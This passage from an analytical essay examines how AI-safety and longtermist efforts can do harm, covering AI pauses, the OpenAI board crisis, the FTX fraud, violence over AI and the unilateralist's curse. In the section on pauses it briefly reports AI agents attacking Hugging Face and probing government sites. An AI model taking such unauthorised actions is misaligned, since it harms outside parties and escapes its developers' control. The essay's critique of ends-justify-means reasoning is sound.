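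Security involves a similar trade-off. Wiblin described a proposal from people at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, in which the United States and China would avoid a military race because each feared that the other could sabotage its AI. Making AI systems much harder to sabotage would weaken that deterrent. Karnofsky agreed that this could happen, but thought that two frightened governments might go ahead with systems they suspected of being sabotaged, in which case better security would have been worth having.

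When advisers don't know which danger is greater, they often recommend giving the government the power to act later. A company that keeps its options open can ignore the bad ones, but Karnofsky argues that option value is a bad concept in policy because somebody other than the adviser will decide how to use the power. Nobody knows who will be in office when it matters, or whether they will share the adviser's goals.

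An adviser might support a law that lets a minister take over any large data centre in an emergency while thinking only of the minister then in office. If there is a 70% chance that ministers will use the law well, doing 10 units of good, and a 30% chance that they will use it to crush their opponents, doing 30 units of harm, its expected value is 7 − 9 = −2. Courts, expiry dates and narrow definitions can improve these odds, so the details of such a law may matter more than whether it passes.

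Karnofsky thinks that most AI policy either centralises or decentralises power, and so has a nearly 50% chance of doing harm. He extends the point to technical work, since officials base their decisions partly on how well alignment research seems to be going. That is a good reason for humility about any single policy. But some policies, such as requiring companies to report serious accidents, affect the distribution of power much less than others, and an uncertain adviser can start with those.

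### Would a pause help?

MIRI and others want governments to halt development of the most advanced AI so that safety research, laws and treaties have time to catch up. The benefit of a pause would depend on how well people used the time.

Opponents of a pause fear it would stop only those who agree to it. Suppose a careful company is a year ahead of a reckless one. If it pauses for six months, it keeps a six-month lead and gains six months for safety work. If it pauses for 18 months while the reckless company keeps working, the reckless company overtakes it. A country that pauses alone faces the same problem.

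Another objection to a pause is that AI might advance in a sudden jump when it ends. If the computing power available for training kept growing fourfold a year, developers would have twice as much after six months and 16 times as much after two years. They could then train a system far beyond anything that safety researchers had been able to study. Christiano's worry about developers rushing to catch up is similar. Supporters of a pause answer that governments could also limit the supply of advanced chips, and that companies forbidden to train larger models would buy fewer chips. But a worldwide ban on large training runs would need inspectors who could examine any big data centre, and would give whoever controlled the inspectors considerable power.

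For years, both sides had to argue mostly from theory. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and no leading company did so. Competitive pressure was still evident in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

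Then companies began to pause after all. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had stopped some training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, after further incidents, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

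These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, but they don't show that a long pause would work. Companies stopped because their own systems had broken the rules, so a warning about a danger that hasn't appeared yet might not have the same effect. At fourfold growth a year, a two-week pause leaves developers with only about 5% more computing power, which is too little to test the worry about a sudden jump. Rivals also carried on. Google announced a new leading model on 30 September, though it must have planned the announcement for some time.

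Public calls to slow down have also had mixed results. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and then cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace themselves and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. But Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the agreement that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary. Around the same time, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel is much less than a treaty, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that asking for restraint simply hands victory to China.

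The evidence so far favours short pauses tied to a particular failure, with a clear condition for restarting. The case for a long pause depends mainly on whether all the major powers would take part. A researcher who persuades only the most careful country to adopt one could easily make things worse.

### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

Some researchers go beyond giving advice and seek the power to make decisions themselves. This is one of Christiano's exceptions to his view that accidental harms are seldom large.

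A struggle for power involves deliberate conflict, whereas the harm from an ordinary research project is mostly a side effect. If the researcher has misjudged who deserves to win, all the effort put into winning does harm. Opponents will also fight back, and may end up stronger than before.

OpenAI's board provides an example. A non-profit then controlled the company, and the non-profit's directors had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity and none to make money for investors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Two of them, Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that it had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

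The directors gave staff and investors very little explanation. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. If they had left, the board would have kept its authority over a nearly empty company, and much of OpenAI's expertise would have moved to Microsoft, which had no such mission. Within five days the directors agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had removed him left the board.

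Many people saw Altman's dismissal as an attempt by effective altruists to slow down AI. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. Toner's account fits the first finding reasonably well, since directors need to be able to trust what a chief executive tells them to oversee safety.

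If OpenAI's directors wanted stronger oversight when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they weakened it instead, at least in the short term. The threat of dismissal could restrain him only while people believed that the board could carry it out, and the affair showed that employees and investors could overrule the board. It also made it easier for critics to portray people who worry about AI as plotters.

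The main defence of the directors is that the board's power may never have been real. In that case they lost little by using it, and the public learned something important about how much such arrangements are worth. The directors might have succeeded if they had explained themselves better. But they evidently had no plan for what to do if the staff sided with Altman, a problem they could have foreseen without any special knowledge of AI.

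### Political opposition

Campaigns for new laws can also create opponents. Schmied's *a brief list of ways ai safety efforts could be net negative* lists political polarisation among the dangers. If one party comes to see AI safety as its rival's issue, it may oppose measures it would otherwise have accepted and repeal them when it wins power.

Organised opposition to strict AI rules has grown. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured such rules. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

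These sums don't show that safety campaigners caused a backlash. Companies lobby against most rules that would cost them money, so they would probably have opposed an effective law however campaigners had asked for it. Such opposition can be a sign that a campaign is working. The campaign does net harm only if it leaves the rules weaker, or people less willing to take up the subject, than they would have been without it.

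Voters hadn't split along party lines over AI in 2025. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. A clumsy campaign could damage this broad agreement, but there was little sign that any had done so yet.

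Karnofsky suggests a way of seeking influence that makes fewer enemies. Farm animal campaigners have needed as few as ten protesters to win pledges from food companies, because they ask for changes that cost the company little. He thinks people worried about AI could do something similar, although most of the work would be deciding what to ask for. AI companies already compete for employees by claiming to care about safety, so a little pressure might be enough.

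Wiblin objected that xAI had kept going, and presumably kept hiring, after its chatbot praised Hitler. Karnofsky accepted that some companies would remain worse than others, but thought the world could still be much safer if the leading ones improved. A modest request is also less likely to do serious harm if it is mistaken, since a company can easily drop a measure that was easy to adopt.

### Saying nothing has consequences too

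Staying silent is also risky. If the most careful experts keep quiet, governments will still get advice about dangerous technologies, but mainly from salesmen and generals. Harteck had written to the German War Office before Einstein wrote to Roosevelt, so American scientists could not have kept the idea of a bomb from the Nazis by saying nothing.

Many warnings also have no visible effect. In 1934, Szilard applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction and asked the authorities to keep it secret, hoping they would take an interest and fund research. They agreed to the secrecy but not the funding. Wellerstein told Grace that nobody yet knew of a reaction that would work, and that people saw Szilard, perhaps reasonably, as something of a crank. In September 1945, Bush warned President Truman that a secret race to build atomic bombs could lead to "a very unhappy world", and recommended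 international collaboration. The race happened anyway, though his warning didn't make it worse.

Another of Szilard's warnings probably did help. When he heard about fission in 1939, he asked physicists in several countries not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. British, American and Danish scientists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in Paris published his measurements. The effort seemed to have failed, but it got physicists into the habit of checking papers for military risks, and Szilard later persuaded American scientists to keep their results secret.

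In January 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe made a mistake that led his colleagues to rule out graphite for slowing neutrons in a reactor. According to the Department of Energy, American secrecy kept them from learning of the mistake through published work. They had to rely on heavy water, which was expensive and came from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly attacked. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilard's most important contribution, well ahead of the letter to Roosevelt.

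It may not have changed the outcome. If Popp and colleagues are right that Germany never began a bomb programme, a working reactor wouldn't necessarily have led to a weapon. But they also think plutonium was the only remotely feasible route to a German bomb, and making plutonium requires a reactor. Szilard had asked a fairly small group of people to make a small sacrifice, which they could stop making at any time. If he had been wrong about the danger, the main loss would have been a delay to some physics papers.

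## Does believing the stakes are vast lead people to act badly?

By Bostrom's arithmetic, a cut in existential risk too small to detect could be worth a hundred million lives. Next to a figure like that, almost any ordinary wrong looks small, and a researcher might reason as follows:

1. The future could contain so many lives that even a tiny cut in existential risk outweighs any ordinary harm.
2. This project would make such a cut.
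3. So if the project needs a lie, a theft or a threat, it is right to go ahead.

Suppose a longtermist researcher wants $1 million from a donor who would otherwise spend it on bed nets, and she believes her project would lower existential risk by one in ten billion. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, that reduction is worth a million lives. The bed nets would save about 200, at $5,000 each. If she can get the money only by inventing results, lying appears to save 5,000 times as many lives as the bed nets would.

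The same arithmetic can seem to justify mass killing. The mathematician Olle Häggström warned of this in *Here Be Dragons* (2016) by imagining an American president who learns that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one in a million chance of wiping out humanity. On Bostrom's figures, that is an expected loss of ten billion lives, so the president might conclude that he should kill all 80 million or so people in Germany to eliminate the risk.

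Many people would reject the third step because they think some acts are wrong however good the results. Consequentialists judge acts only by their results, so they can't object on those grounds, but they have other reasons to reject the conclusion.

### Where the reasoning fails

The size of the future can't settle whether the lie is worthwhile, because it multiplies the costs as well as the benefits. Suppose the lie lowers existential risk by *b* if nobody finds out, but raises it by *h* if somebody does, which happens with probability *p*. In expected lives, the lie is worth

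10<sup>16</sup> × [(1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*].

This is negative whenever *p* is above *b*/(*b* + *h*), however many people the future contains.

*h* can easily be larger than *b*, because a scandal also hurts colleagues who did nothing wrong. In the earlier example, a thousand safety researchers each cut the risk by 1 in 10 million a year. If exposing one liar made the others 1% less effective for a year, the lost risk reduction would be about 1 in a million, as much as she could achieve in ten years of honest work. A lie that gained her one extra year of impact would do net harm if the chance of exposure was above about 9%. An undetected lie can also do damage, since other researchers may build on the invented results.

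People are also bad at recognising the rare cases in which breaking a serious rule would be for the best. Suppose that breaking the rule would be for the best in 10 of every 1,000 cases where somebody is tempted to do it, and that people judge correctly 90% of the time. They will recognise 9 of the 10, but they will also wrongly approve of breaking the rule in 99 of the other 990. So 99 of their 108 approvals, or 92%, will be mistaken. Self-interest makes this worse, because the person judging often stands to gain from breaking the rule.

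Ord makes a related point about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. People who try to apply this standard directly to each decision may do worse by it than people who follow ordinary moral rules. For example, someone who calculates every time might decide to take a friend's possessions because he concludes they would create more happiness in his own house.

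### The collapse of FTX

The most famous case is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *The Predictably Grievous Harms of Effective Altruism* (Crary, Gruen and Adams, 2022) recounts that he grew up a utilitarian, and that MacAskill persuaded him, when he was a student, that he could do the most good by earning to give. He was a billionaire by 30.

Sam Bankman-Fried was open about his appetite for risk. In March 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would play, and keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so after ten rounds it is about 22% higher, but there is a 99.9% chance that the world has been destroyed.

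In February 2022, his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on the long-term future, and by September it had committed about $160 million. MacAskill was one of its advisers. Two months later, a leaked balance sheet raised doubts about Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, which couldn't pay them because much of it had gone to Alameda. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, saying they probably couldn't honour many of their grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

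In November 2023, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. Prosecutors said he had used customers' deposits to cover losses at Alameda, repay loans and buy lavish property (Katersky, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*). He is serving a 25-year sentence, and the court ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. An appeals court upheld the conviction and the forfeiture in June 2026, the same week his application for a presidential pardon became public. In September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and the government's reply is due on 16 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts*).

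Bankman-Fried argues in his petition that FTX was only temporarily short of cash and that customers have since got their money back with interest, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). The appeals court had already rejected that defence. Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* quotes its ruling that customers "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money to Alameda", however strongly he believed he could return it. He had exposed them to a risk they never agreed to take. Even in hindsight, customers who held bitcoin did not recover its full value, because repayments were based on November 2022 prices and a bitcoin cost more than five times as much when repayments began in early 2025.

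### Did his ethics cause the fraud?

Bankman-Fried described himself as an effective altruist, gave large sums to longtermist projects, and publicly defended extreme gambles. It is much less clear that his beliefs led him to take customers' money.

The best evidence that Sam Bankman-Fried's beliefs led him to act badly comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, his trading firm. She testified that he had told her he was a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into utilitarianism. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a shorter sentence, so she had a reason to blame him. But her account is consistent with what he had said in public about risk.

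On the other side, Bankman-Fried has always denied stealing anything, and someone who thinks he is only borrowing doesn't need a theory that justifies theft. Many financiers have misused customers' money without a philosophy to justify it, and much of the spending had nothing to do with charity. Shortly after the collapse, he agreed in messages to a *Vox* reporter that his talk of ethics had been largely a front, though he later said he hadn't been referring to his charitable giving.

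Bankman-Fried's views on risk probably mattered more than his views on theft. Someone who stakes everything whenever the odds are slightly favourable will eventually lose everything, and here much of it belonged to other people. Effective altruism also gave him a good reputation and loyal staff. Ellison and Nishad Singh, another executive who pleaded guilty, both had ties to the movement, which makes it harder to dismiss the fraud as one man's eccentricity.

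### What it cost other people

80,000 Hours calls FTX's collapse a huge setback for the reputation of every area that Bankman-Fried claimed to want to help. The best figures come from a Rethink Priorities survey of effective altruists in December 2022. Over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders, though most still trusted its organisations. Satisfaction with the community fell by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale. The survey probably understates the damage, because people who had already left in disgust were unlikely to answer.

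Most of the public had no opinion of effective altruism to begin with. In a survey of about 6,000 American adults, which Rethink Priorities published before the collapse, fewer than 3% seemed to know what it was. The reputational damage was therefore probably greatest among the journalists, officials and donors who had been paying attention, who are also the people longtermist researchers most need to persuade.

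Compared with a world in which FTX never existed, longtermist projects lost mainly their reputation and the time they spent on plans they then had to abandon. Charities also lost grants they had been counting on, and some gave money back. Effective Ventures, then the parent organisation of 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay about $27 million. But without FTX, most of that money would never have reached longtermist projects.

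The collapse also led Karnofsky to conclude that recruiting people to effective altruism was less valuable than he had thought, because one of the movement's biggest apparent successes now seemed to have done harm. A community organiser in Berlin replied that the movement needed to oversee its members better, which would require more money for organisers. The organiser was raising funds for such a job at the time, but the argument is reasonable, because cutting the budget would probably make organisers focus even more on recruitment numbers.

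### Do longtermist ideas invite this?

Some critics blame the ideas themselves. Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to support longtermism, argued in 2021 that a doctrine that promises almost unlimited future value can excuse almost any atrocity in the present, and cited Häggström's example. Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, also warned that year that a focus on existential risk could justify nearly anything that improves humanity's odds. Crary and her co-authors, all philosophers or outside critics of the movement, consider the harm predictable. They describe Bankman-Fried as the poster boy for earning to give, in a movement that had urged young people to make as much money as they could.

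Longtermists had warned against such conduct before FTX collapsed. In *The Precipice*, Ord told readers never to act without integrity, because people feel licensed to do whatever it takes when the stakes are immense, and one person who does so could discredit the whole cause. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and that it may be wrong to do harm even for the sake of the best outcome. MacAskill pointed to these passages after the collapse.

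In September 2022, two months before FTX failed, Karnofsky published an essay on the perils of maximisation. He argued that effective altruists try to maximise something they can't define or measure and don't agree about, so anyone who pursued it without restraint would probably do something terrible. He took comfort that most effective altruists he knew were more moderate. After the collapse, he said he would now write that part less reassuringly.

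Ord later explained the danger with the example of a swimmer. Training harder at first improves her times and her health, but by 80% of the possible effort she has made all the easy improvements. To take the last few seconds off her times, she has to sacrifice her friendships and her career, and perhaps take steroids. If swimming fast isn't the only thing that matters, going from 80% to 100% leaves her much worse off.

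He also compared the effects of character with those of choosing a good charity. The best charities may do thousands of times more good than others, while character might multiply a person's impact by something between −1 and 1, or perhaps 3 for a saint. This small range matters because the multiplier can be negative, and then everything the person has done to increase their impact increases the harm. A heavy left tail in impact requires a factor that can be negative, and character is an obvious candidate.

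These replies show that leading longtermists didn't endorse fraud, but Torres could fairly answer that the warnings failed to stop the movement's most prominent donor. Some of the replies also rest on calculation, so someone could still conclude that his own case is the exception. An absolute limit, such as a rule against harming people even for the best outcome, rules out such exceptions, and a person can accept that limit while still believing that the long-run future is a key moral priority. People have also done terrible things for nations, religions and revolutions, so the danger isn't peculiar to longtermism, although the stakes it describes are unusually large and can be used to excuse harm.

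### Violence over AI

On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, setting fire to a gate but injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction", in which he allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he must lead by example. California prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder, and in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing.

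Five months earlier, OpenAI had told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people there. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the co-founder had allegedly assaulted a colleague during a dispute in which he suggested giving up non-violence. *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (Axios, 2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence as of April.

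The main organisations condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that violence had no place in the debate. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had posted 34 messages on its public forum over two years, one of which led moderators to warn him. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told it would.

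Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows these groups critically, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. PauseAI argues that frightened people are more dangerous without a peaceful movement to join. Both could be right, since a warning might push one person towards violence while a well-run group holds another back. But a great many people have heard these warnings and very few have attacked anyone, so a researcher who describes the risk accurately is unlikely to cause an attack. Violence doesn't help the cause. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that within days of the attack, some figures in Silicon Valley were accusing AI critics in general of inspiring it.

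### Researchers, founders and donors

An ordinary researcher has few chances to commit a fraud that anyone outside the field would notice, and is more likely to be tempted to exaggerate a danger, hide an awkward result or stay quiet about who paid for the work. In 2009 Daniele Fanelli pooled anonymous surveys of scientists and found that about 2% admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, and up to a third admitted to lesser questionable practices. Nobody has shown that longtermists are more or less honest than scientists in general. Most such misconduct would waste colleagues' time without setting back the whole field.

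Founders and large donors are more dangerous, partly because they control more money and fewer people can overrule them (OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman but couldn't keep him out). They may also be unusually willing to take risks. Suppose a thousand people each stake everything they own on ten bets in a row, with a 51% chance of doubling their money each time. About one of them will have anything left, and that person will be roughly a thousand times richer. A movement that seeks rich donors will tend to find people like this winner, who seem brilliant because they were lucky and see no reason to stop gambling.

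Researchers can add to this danger without being dishonest, by recruiting such a donor, advising him or letting him benefit from their reputation. Karnofsky had some concerns about Bankman-Fried before FTX collapsed, but largely thought they weren't his responsibility, because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with the company. He later wished he had asked whether it was good for the movement to become so closely associated with Bankman-Fried, and whether somebody needed to distance the movement from him.

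## Why do harmful projects go ahead, and what stops them?

A harmful project can go ahead even if nearly everyone who knows about it thinks it is a bad idea, because one willing person is often enough to start it. A scientist can publish a paper, a donor can fund a new organisation and a campaigner can ring a journalist without asking the rest of their field.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical team working on an HIV vaccine that accidentally creates an airborne form of the virus. Publishing might help people develop defences, but it might also help somebody make a weapon. Most of the team think publishing is too risky, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. The paper calls this the unilateralist's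 curse, the tendency for a harmful initiative to go ahead because any one of many well-meaning people can start it.

Suppose *N* people are each able to start a project whose true value is *V*. Nobody knows *V*, so each person makes an estimate, which equals *V* plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that an error is smaller than *x*. If the project is harmful, one person correctly leaves it alone with probability *F*(−*V*). The errors are independent, so all *N* people leave it alone with probability *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and the chance that somebody starts it is

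*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a person wrongly approves of the project only when their error exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time. The table shows the chance that somebody starts the project.

| People able to start it | True value −0.5 | True value −1 | True value −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
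| 4 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.21 |

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased, and the average of ten estimates would usually be close to the truth. But the most optimistic person decides what happens, and the largest of ten errors averages about 1.5. A similar problem in economics is the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction often pays too much because the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

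In the model, a good project almost always goes ahead. If its true value is +1 and five people could start it, it is stopped only if all five misjudge it, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

The table shows that ten people are much less likely to start a project worth −2 than one worth −1 if their errors stay the same size as the stakes rise. If a project is ten times as harmful and people's errors are also ten times as large, someone is just as likely to start it, and it does ten times the damage. Longtermist research seems closer to this second case, because estimates of effects on the far future can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

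The clearest historical example from Bostrom and his co-authors is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many landowners could have imported them, but it took only one, Thomas Austin, who brought in a dozen or two in 1859 and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The same arithmetic applies to a single researcher. If she considers ten projects that are each worth −1, and her errors in judging them are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one will look good to her.

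### Three ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for people to share their evidence before anyone acts. If five people average their estimates, the chance that they approve a project worth −1 falls from 58% to about 1%. But they may not know of one another, or they may disagree about whether to share the evidence at all, as the HIV team did. People also often still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

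Another remedy requires no communication. Experienced bidders avoid the winner's curse by bidding less than they think an item is worth. Similarly, someone who could start a risky project can suppose that their estimate of its value is the highest, and act only if the project still looks good. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far above zero an estimate should be before anyone acts, assuming projects' true values also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is 0.54 when two people could act and 1 when four could.

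With four people and a threshold of 1, a project worth −1 goes ahead about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and one worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. In practice, people seldom know how many others could act and can't put real projects on a scale like this, so the useful lesson is to require a higher estimated benefit when many others have had the same opportunity and not taken it.

The third remedy is to let the group decide. People can still believe the group is wrong, as long as they don't act on that belief. Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting only the tallest person start a project. In a group of five, a project worth −1 would then go ahead 16% of the time. A majority vote cuts that to 3%. When a vote is impossible, each person can choose to act only if they think a majority would agree.

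Scientists have done something like this. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss whether the experiments were safe. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines for restarting the work.

Deciding who should have a vote is harder. If only people able to carry out a project can vote on it, the vote excludes those who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. National laws can also shift the problem from individual researchers to countries, because a researcher can go wherever the laws are most favourable to the work.

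*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out that perfectly rational people wouldn't simply act on their own estimates, even without a rule. A scientist's decision to publish makes a difference only if nobody else publishes. In that case, the others presumably all thought publishing was harmful, so she should doubt her own judgement and stay silent. But the others may have reasoned the same way. If so, their silence isn't evidence of what they think, and she should trust her judgement after all. One stable solution is for each person who favours publishing to do so only some of the time.

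For example, suppose 15 scientists each form an impression that is right 75% of the time, that a harmful paper and a beneficial one are equally likely, and that the two possible mistakes are equally bad. If they all act on their impressions, a harmful paper appears 99% of the time. Careful reasoning lowers this to 43%, because in the stable outcome a scientist with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15%. A majority vote lowers it to less than 2%, so talking to one another helps much more than careful reasoning alone.

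Some evidence suggests that people do reason this way. The post cites a jury experiment in which individuals responded to this kind of strategic consideration, and a study of federal auctions in which firms' bids were impressively rational. But a firm that bids too much loses its own money and can learn from the next auction, while a researcher deciding whether to publish something dangerous may face that decision once and never find out whether she was right.

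### When one person can say no

The curse works in reverse when everyone has to agree, because one party's mistake can block a good project. If four countries must all ratify a treaty worth +1, and each judges it with the same errors as before, there is a 50% chance that at least one refuses. A field that gave everyone a veto to avoid harm would therefore lose many of its best projects.

80,000 Hours recommends a rule between the two extremes. People should discuss a risky project with others in the field, and drop it if a significant minority still think it would do significant harm. It sharply distinguishes thinking a project would do serious harm from thinking it would achieve little.

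That distinction matters a great deal in the model. Suppose ten people judge a project and any two of them can stop it. If they object whenever their estimate is below zero, they block a project worth +1 about 49% of the time. If they object only when their estimate is below −1, they block it about 2% of the time and still stop 99% of projects worth −1. So a colleague's lack of enthusiasm is a poor reason to give up a project, but two informed colleagues expecting serious damage is a good one. This also gives critics a reason to say how bad they think a project is, and whether they merely find it dull.

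### Mavericks and the historical record

The main objection to conformity is that people who defied their peers have done a lot of good. Bostrom and his co-authors admit it isn't clear that the world would be better off if everyone had always followed their principle. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013), an earlier version of their paper, conceded that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing. Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who had once believed in the missile gap, is another awkward case. He later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't.

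They offer three replies. People may remember the mavericks who were right and forget the larger number who did harm. Humanity may also have been lucky. Most of these acts relied on the same bet, that new knowledge would turn out to be good, so a long run of successes is weaker evidence than it looks. Finally, earlier societies may have demanded so much deference that a bias towards acting alone brought them closer to the right balance.

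The last two replies have different implications today. If people were just lucky, researchers should start conforming now. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, removing the curse would help only where people no longer defer too much. Bostrom and his co-authors think science may be one such field, because scientists now win prizes for originality.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the pressure to conform is still strong. Dissenters risk lawsuits, lost funding and missed promotions, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. Its examples of beneficial unilateral action include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Holocaust, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The essay accepts that areas such as weapons technology need caution, but says that people in those areas already understand the dangers.

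The examples of Schindler and Tubman are strong arguments for defying bad institutions but weak arguments against the model, which assumes that everyone is trying to do good and that they disagree only about what would work. The Nazi officials Schindler defied were not trying to do good, so the model doesn't imply that he should have deferred to them. A commenter on the essay makes the same objection about Galileo and Ellsberg, and adds that the model fits effective altruists unusually well because they share so many values.

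The essay's claim about weapons technology is also too optimistic. Informed scientists disagreed about whether publishing the horsepox work was dangerous, and the team that wanted to publish made the decision.

Another of its examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. According to 80,000 Hours, infections on his unit fell sharply, but after a series of misunderstandings and quarrels his colleagues came to see him as a crank, the hospital demoted him, and doctors there gave up handwashing. Thousands of patients died over the following decades. Semmelweis was right to trust his evidence, but he needed other people's cooperation to make the change last. Many longtermist researchers similarly rely on governments and companies to adopt their work.

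### Where the curse matters most

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument for the curse but thinks societies already deal with many cases of it. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to catch such problems. Similarly, most new businesses fail, but the economy benefits from founders who try ideas that other people think are worthless.

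Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, where nobody has built such protections. In the 1920s, for example, nobody could stop the inventor of leaded petrol. He says that future AI would belong in all three categories. His reply seems right, and it explains why the historical record is a poor guide here. Most of the mavericks people admire worked where others could correct their mistakes.

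The model also overstates the danger when people's errors are correlated. If ten people all rely on the same expert, they effectively make a single judgment, and the chance that somebody starts a project worth −1 falls from 82% to 16%. If half the variation in their errors is shared, the chance is about 54%. But shared errors also make a vote less useful, because it adds little to any one member's judgment.

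Reversible actions are also less dangerous. If people can notice and stop a bad project after it has done only a tenth of its potential harm, it makes more sense to let people try things. Withholding a dangerous result is reversible because the scientist can still publish it later, but publishing it can't be undone.

### Rewards without penalties

So far, we have assumed that everyone is trying to do good. Money and prestige can make the problem worse by rewarding people for taking risks they know are bad for the world.

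Impact markets are an example. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* compares them to venture capital for charity. A project's founder sells shares in it to investors, who pay for the work. If the project succeeds, a charitable funder later buys the shares, and the investors make a profit.

Ofer and Cotton-Barratt argue in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* that impact markets reward gambles that people can foresee will do harm on average. A project's shares are valuable if it does good, but worthless if it does nothing or causes a disaster. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 90% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Its expected value to the world is −$800,000, but its shares are worth $100,000, so investors will pay for it even if everyone involved agrees that it is a bad idea.

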